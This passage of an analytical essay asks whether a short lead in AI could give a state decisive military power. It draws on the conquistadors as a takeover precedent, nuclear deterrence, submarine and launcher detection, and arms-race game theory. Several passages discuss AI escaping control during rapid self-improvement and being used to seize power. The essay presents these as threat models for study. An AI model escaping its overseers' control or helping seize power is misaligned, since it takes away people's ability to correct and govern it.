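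This is also a problem for the claim that a self-reinforcing lead can't be overtaken. If the follower goes through the same steps as the leader four months later, it stays four months behind, however fast both improve. The gap in capability may still grow enormously, and that could be enough for the leader to win. But the delay grows only if something holds the follower back, such as a shortage of chips or an attack by the leader.

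Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could be decisive if progress is very fast, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them. This is the most plausible way to use a short lead, since software doesn't have to be manufactured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars between countries with strong hacking abilities. Most of that record predates AI that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, so it is a weak guide to what superhuman AI could do. But the victim may repair its networks within days or weeks, so the leader would need other forces ready to take advantage of the attack before then.

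### What intelligence has to wait for

The speed-up itself is uncertain, because research involves more than thinking. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He expects such systems to change the world, but asks how much each extra bit of intelligence would add. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once there are no planes left for them to fly.

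Amodei calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his essay, lists five things that can hold a very intelligent system back:

- experiments that take time
- missing data
- systems too complex to predict
- people who resist or have to stay involved
- the laws of physics

All five apply to weapons research. A full test firing of a new rocket motor takes as long as the motor burns, and engineers may have to store the motor for months to learn whether the fuel cracks.

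Under Amdahl's law, even if AI did all the thinking instantly, it could make weapons development ten times as fast only if the remaining steps took up no more than a tenth of the present total time. For a 60-fold speed-up, the limit would be a sixtieth. The US Army took about two years to get from its first Precision Strike Missiles to full production, and a tenfold speed-up would have to shorten that stage to about ten weeks.

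Recent results in mathematics show what AI can do when research needs only thought and computing power. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find good approximate answers to many optimisation problems. OpenAI also published a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, so nobody had to build anything to check it. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

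The same abilities should help with the parts of weapons research that resemble mathematics, such as codes, guidance algorithms and some of the theory behind new sensors. They would help less with a new explosive, whose behaviour depends on the impurities in a particular batch.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

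A backlog can grow even if AI is speeding up science, because a laboratory may be testing twice as many ideas as before but coming up with three times as many. Still, the survey fits Amodei's account, and testing a missile is usually slower and more expensive than testing a hypothesis in a laboratory.

Better thinking can also make each test more useful. Suppose a test range can try ten designs a month and one design in 20 works, so engineers find a working design every two months. If AI proposes designs that work half the time, the same range finds five a month, ten times as many. It can't find more than ten a month, because it can test only ten. The gain from choosing better designs is therefore largest in fields where most attempts now fail.

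AI could also replace some tests with simulations, run several tests at once or design cheaper test equipment. Amodei expects AI to get round many of these obstacles over time, but not the laws of physics. He also expects AI that improves AI to have a smaller effect than many people imagine, because its returns diminish too. He and Aschenbrenner disagree largely about how long it will take to get round the obstacles. If it takes ten years, a follower four months behind will probably get round them at about the same time as the leader.

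### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hendrycks and colleagues compared superintelligence to the Conquistadors. Five years earlier, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had used the same precedent in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that a small force can take over a large region without an overwhelming advantage.

| Commander | European troops | Opponents | Result |
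|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, from 1519 | about 500 at first, about 1,000 in the final attack | the Aztec empire, with several million people | took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | the Inca empire, which was much bigger | captured the emperor at their first meeting, but Spain needed until 1572 for full control |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 | several richer states, some with more cannons | took important ports |

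These numbers leave out most of the people who fought for the Europeans. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal. Kokotajlo says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, and he describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory attracts allies for the next battle.

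Disease also helped the Spaniards greatly. Smallpox killed five to eight million people in Mexico in 1519 and 1520, according to *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002). *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* estimates that this was a fifth to a third of the population. Smallpox also killed Cuitláhuac, who had led the Aztecs after the Spaniards killed the previous emperor. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and probably killed their emperor, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the throne.

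A reader objected to Kokotajlo that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. The reader argued that Africans had time to resist because they were already immune to European diseases. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the precedent might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. One of his replies is that disease played no part in Afonso's success.

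That reply is only partly convincing. Afonso wanted ports, which ships could supply and defend, and didn't try to rule the empires behind them, so the Europeans conquered least in the one case without an epidemic.

Historians disagree about how much of the remaining advantage came from technology. *Burying the White Gods* (2003), an article in the *American Historical Review*, gives technology the central role, but its definition includes ships, navigation tools, horses and printing presses as well as weapons. It also rejects the story that the Aztecs mistook the Spaniards for gods, and argues that they recognised the technological gap at once and responded intelligently. Douglas Daniel, who compared how the two armies fought, considers Spanish infantry tactics and cavalry critical. *Myths of military revolution* finds that the innovations said to explain European conquests were missing from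 the expeditions, and gives more weight to local support.

Kokotajlo thinks technology mattered but was far from enough to explain the Spanish conquests. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, and suggests the Spaniards' extra advantage was experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

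The inference from these conquests to AI is weaker. No AI has experience of conquering the world, so Kokotajlo has to assume that greater intelligence would substitute for that experience. An AI might also face opponents who had read about Cortés and were watching for the same tricks, whereas the emperor Pizarro captured had never met a European army.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that AI could win through superior long-range strategy, which they call "3-dimensional chess", partly because the future is very hard to predict. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could foresee every move for the next ten years. Far greater intelligence might extend a useful forecast only slightly, as with the enemy column whose predicted position becomes ten times less accurate each day.

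This objection is weaker against the conquistador precedent, because Cortés had no such plan. He knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, could not have predicted the epidemic, and had to march back to the coast to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He succeeded by reacting quickly to what he found. An AI could likewise gain a great deal from being slightly better at each negotiation or battle, as long as it could correct its course afterwards. The new-weapons argument doesn't depend on long forecasts either, since an engineer can invent a better radar without knowing who will govern France in ten years.

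The conquistadors' victories show that a modest lead in weapons can have enormous effects when the other side is divided and in crisis, but not that a lead in technology is enough by itself. The closest lesson for a government that hopes to dominate others with AI may be that it would still need allies.

### Can the leader keep its rivals behind?

Rivals could shorten or end the leader's advantage in several ways, the simplest of which is to steal the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level can stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

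A rival that can't steal the AI may try to stop its development. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a secret American project could work, because satellites would easily spot a huge computing site in the desert and an enemy could attack it. Bombing a data centre might start a larger war, but a country that expects to lose its independence has a strong reason to take that risk. However, the leading country might spread its computing across many places or hide the project until it was too late to stop it.

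AI may help the leader defend itself against both threats. The leader can use systems that find software flaws to fix its own networks first, and better surveillance can detect spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their objections is conclusive, partly because nobody knows whether AI will help hackers more than defenders.

Their last objection is harder to answer with more technology. A country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and very fast progress makes AI harder to control. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if people let AI improve itself at full speed. The rapid progress that would turn a short lead into a large one could therefore leave no country in control of its AI.

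Aschenbrenner proposes using part of the lead to slow down, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point to make the AI safer. With a two-year lead and a tenfold speed-up, that would reduce the final gap from 18 years of research to 13.5, which might still be decisive. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put the leading country behind. A short lead may therefore be the most dangerous for everyone, because the leader can gain little from it without taking the greatest risks.

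The size of the gap depends on all of these things. Suppose a country has a two-year lead in AI and could make weapons research ten times as fast, but a rival steals its AI after six months. The gap is 4.5 years instead of 18. If testing also limits the speed-up to threefold, the gap is only one year. For a lead of months to become one of decades, AI would have to speed up testing as much as design, and rivals would have to be unable to copy the AI or attack the project in the meantime. Factories would then have to produce the new weapons before the follower had its own. The proofs of 2026 make very fast design more believable, but there is much less evidence for the other conditions.

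## When would a state have enough military AI?

Even if AI keeps producing better weapons, a state may not need all of them. A government that wants to dominate the world has to stay far ahead of everyone else, but one that only wants to avoid being conquered might be able to stop at some point. Three conditions would have to hold:

1. The state's aim is limited.
2. An opponent's further progress cannot stop the state from achieving that aim.
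3. Both sides can tell that this is so.

The last condition matters because governments act on what they believe. A state that has enough military AI will keep building more if it doubts that it has enough, and a rival that wrongly thinks it could win may attack.

### Conquest and defence against invasion

Conquest is the aim for which a state is least likely to have enough military AI. Suppose Blue's AI is good enough to take a province from Red this year. Red can improve its drones, lay more mines or find an ally, so the same AI may not be enough next year. Blue could stop improving its AI only if Red could not adapt.

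A defender's aim is more limited, and its threshold is often lower, because an invasion has to succeed at every stage and the defender doesn't have to match the invader's AI at all of them. Suppose an invader has to locate the defender's guns, cross the border, break through, supply its troops and hold the ground, with a 90% chance of managing each. The invasion then succeeds about 59% of the time. If the defender concentrates on the supply routes and cuts the invader's chance of supplying its troops to 30%, the invasion succeeds only about 20% of the time.

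A low threshold can still rise. In the earlier example of ten border crossings, 500 tanks were enough to stop any number of equally good attackers, but not better ones. Careful hiding may also stop working if AI learns to find well-hidden troops. An invader that can't see how strong the defence is may underestimate it and attack anyway.

### What would it take to disarm a nuclear power?

Secure retaliation is a better candidate for what counts as enough. As Brodie saw, a nuclear-armed state doesn't have to defeat its attacker's forces, as long as it can still destroy enough of the attacker's cities after being attacked.

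A large lead in AI might not let a country force a nuclear-armed rival to give way on the issues that rival cares about most. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025, made this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on such issues, because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation.

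An attacker could remove that limit by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shooting down the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with all three but doubt it will make a disarming attack reliable unless progress is extremely fast.

### Finding every submarine

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for tiny wakes on the surface.

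Navies are already using AI to hunt for submarines. In July 2026, US Navy helicopters near Hawaii dropped floating microphones called sonobuoys and used Lockheed Martin's AI to analyse the sounds. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports the company's claims that a crew can follow eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before, and that retraining the software on a new sound takes less than five minutes. These improvements are useful, but they don't show that the system can find a quiet submarine that is trying to hide.

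Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. One reason, according to Stefanick (2025) in *Undersea nuclear forces*, is that software sensitive enough to catch fainter submarines also raises more false alarms. The distance at which submarines can hear each other appears to be shrinking despite better software.

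Others expect more from new sensors. According to an article from City St George's, a London university, networks of drones, satellites and magnetic sensors will leave even quiet submarines fewer places to hide. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes large fleets of radar and laser satellites, whose lasers would reach submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. But Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that basic physics limits how far and how fast anyone can communicate with such drones. If a drone's report on a submarine's location arrived an hour late, it would be of little use to a missile crew.

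Better sensors may also help the submarines' owners. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. Stefanick points out that sensors are easier to install and maintain there than in a distant enemy's waters, so both countries could use them to detect American submarines searching for theirs.

The attacker also has to find every submarine at about the same time, since just one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has ten at sea, and the chance of tracking each one doesn't depend on whether the others are tracked.

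| Chance of tracking each submarine | Chance of tracking all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Raising the chance of finding each submarine from 50% to 90% still leaves the attacker likely to miss at least one, but raising it to 99% makes finding them all likely. Returns to better detection therefore rise steeply before they level off, so slow progress so far would not prove that submarines will stay safe. In practice the chances are not independent, because a breakthrough could expose the whole fleet and a good countermeasure could hide it again.

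Something like this has happened before, on a smaller scale. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. But the Navy never tracked them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

### Missiles on trucks

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night. AI may help more in finding these trucks than in searching at sea, because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can examine.

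An attacker needs recent information. A research proposal, the Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, points out that gaps of tens of minutes in satellite coverage would repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres unseen. Suppose a launcher can drive in any direction and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. The attacker has to cover a circle whose radius is the launcher's speed times the gap:

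warheads needed ≈ (speed × gap / 3 km)²

| Launcher's speed | 30-minute gap | 5-minute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | about 45 warheads | 2 warheads |
| 80 km/h | about 180 warheads | 5 warheads |

Cutting the gap to a sixth reduces the number of warheads needed about 36-fold. Knowing the roads would reduce it further. But doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the number, and the defender can do that without AI. The defender can also put nets over roads, build decoys, or attack the satellites in a crisis. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expect new technologies to make mobile launchers and submarines easier to track, but also to help their owners deceive the searchers.

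A country can protect its launchers with much worse AI than its rival's, as long as it knows that it needs to protect them. Its AI doesn't have to be as good as the attacker's to be enough, because it only has to keep some of its weapons hidden.

### Disabling the order to retaliate

An attacker that can't find every nuclear weapon might still be able to block the order to use them. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and aircraft. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy these bunkers, so knowing where they are doesn't help an attacker much.

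Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. A successful cyberattack might delay retaliation while the attacker looks for the remaining launchers. But the attacker can't safely rehearse on the real network, because an intrusion could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, which might leave out a secret backup.

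Retaliation may not need a new order either. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Automation would make such a state harder to disarm, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

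### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. If an attack destroys 90% of a country's 2,000 warheads, the attacker's defences have to intercept the remaining 200.

| First strike destroys | Warheads left | Get through a 95% defence | Get through a 99% defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| 99% | 20 | 1 | 0.2 on average |

Because the improvements multiply, raising both figures to 99% reduces the expected number of nuclear explosions from ten to 0.2. This is the strongest reason to worry about AI that gets better at everything at once.

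Whether two explosions would still deter an attacker is a political question. Many scholars think the threat of retaliation deters as long as a few warheads are likely to get through. The US government has long planned on the assumption that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If a rival thinks this way, ten warheads may be enough to deter it when two are not.

Reaching a 99% interception rate would be extremely hard. A land-based missile fired between the United States and Russia or China travels at about 20 times the speed of sound, can release decoys, and leaves defenders less than 30 minutes to stop it. Suppose 200 warheads arrive with 1,800 decoys and the defender has 400 interceptors that never miss. If the defender can't tell warheads from decoys, it stops about 40 warheads. If AI identifies every decoy, the defender can stop all 200 with half its interceptors. The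 attacker's best response would be to hide data on its decoys, or to stage misleading missile tests so that the AI learns the wrong patterns.

Pimpale argues that AI could make defence affordable. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so an attacker can build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

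That example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. That would bring the price of an interceptor down to that of a missile. Even a tenfold fall would be difficult to achieve. At two rocket companies Pimpale examined, production accounts for 31% to 51% of spending, and research and administration account for the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenfold reduction, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale expects some savings in production too, because much of a component's price comes from engineering and testing.

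A first strike shifts the cost comparison in the attacker's favour. If it destroys 90% of the missiles, the rival has to buy ten for every one that survives, so each surviving missile costs $10 million and even a $1 million interceptor is cheap by comparison. But the attacker would need more interceptors to deal with decoys, and interceptors in orbit would often be on the wrong side of the Earth. A rival could also avoid missiles. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could reach a coastal city.

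### How certain would an attacker have to be?

Nobody can test a complete disarming attack beforehand. Suppose a government believes its defence will let only two of 200 warheads through, but sees a 10% chance that an unexpected flaw makes the whole defence fail. The expected number of explosions is then

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 ≈ 22

Even a defence that stops every warhead when it works lowers this only to 20. Most of the danger then comes from the possible flaw, so better AI helps mainly if it gives leaders good reason to trust the plan.

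*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for when a first strike would be worth it. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attack. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If we ignore the cost of the attack itself, the gain must be worth at least a ninth of the damage when the chance of success is 90%, and at least a ninety-ninth when it is 99%. AI that raises the chance of success therefore makes an attack more tempting. But if the damage would be a national catastrophe, the gain would have to be large even at 99%, and leaders also have moral and political reasons to hold back. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s to disarm the Soviet Union.

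### When progress outruns the defender

Most of the reassuring forecasts assume that both sides have time to adapt. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. If AI made submarine detection improve ten times as fast, 20 years of progress would take two. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century.

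The attacker would also need time to build satellites, drones and interceptors, and rivals would see many of them. But Winter-Levy warns that software that extracts more from existing data would be much harder to notice. A country might then keep moving its launchers in the old way without knowing that they had become easy to find. Being able to retaliate is a limited aim, and an opponent advancing at ordinary speeds probably can't take that ability away, but it is less certain that both sides would know if this changed.

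### The trap in racing to superintelligence

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply the same reasoning to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. The usual argument for racing is that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They reply that such an advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. They add that the leader would have to defeat nuclear retaliation, because it can't impose its will on a rival that can still destroy its cities.

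A country that believes in such an advantage must also expect its rivals to fear it. They might attack its data centres before the AI project is finished, while they can still deter a full-scale response. Preventing rivals from stealing the AI would protect the country's lead but give them more reason to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, preferably with cyberattacks.

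An AI that could defeat every army would also endanger the state that owned it. It could escape control, or the few people who commanded it could use it to seize power at home. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, similarly argue that the winner of the race won't rule the world if deterrence holds, and that everyone is in grave danger if it fails, whoever wins.

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. With their illustrative numbers, one state's payoffs are:

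| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is better if

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is more than one in nine. Inspections would therefore not have to be perfect. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival, and if it were more than 10, it would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

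The main weakness of Katzke and Futerman's argument is that a government may value victory much more highly than they do if it thinks it can keep control of its AI and survive any attack. Pimpale expects a leading state to refuse a treaty because only the state that is behind would gain from it. Still, their argument works well against anyone who assumes that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but that rivals would let someone else build it.

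### Why a state might keep racing

The Cold War shows that having enough weapons doesn't end an arms race. By Brodie's reasoning a few thousand bombs were enough, but the United States and the Soviet Union each went on to build tens of thousands. Similarly, a state whose AI is good enough to protect its nuclear forces could keep racing for several reasons.

A state may be unable to measure its rival's AI. Suppose the state wants 50 warheads to survive any attack. If the rival can destroy 80% of the state's warheads, the state needs 250. If the state fears that the rival has secretly used AI to raise this share to 95%, it needs 1,000. The rival may see the extra 750 warheads as preparation for an attack and build more of its own.

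Inspectors can count warheads more easily than they can judge software. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on military AI in general would probably fail, because the same models have both civilian and military uses. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because satellites can detect the largest data centres. Such a treaty would be much harder to verify if developers learned to train these systems with less computing power or across many small sites.

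Fear of a breakthrough can also keep a race going when both sides would rather stop. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build the superintelligence because that risk is smaller. China's leaders could reason the same way.

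Finally, a state may want more than security. Its leaders may want to win a border war, protect an ally or limit the damage if deterrence fails, and each of these requires more military AI than retaliation does. Even a state with no further military aims would probably keep improving its AI for medicine, science and business, and its rivals could not be sure that it would keep those improvements out of its weapons.
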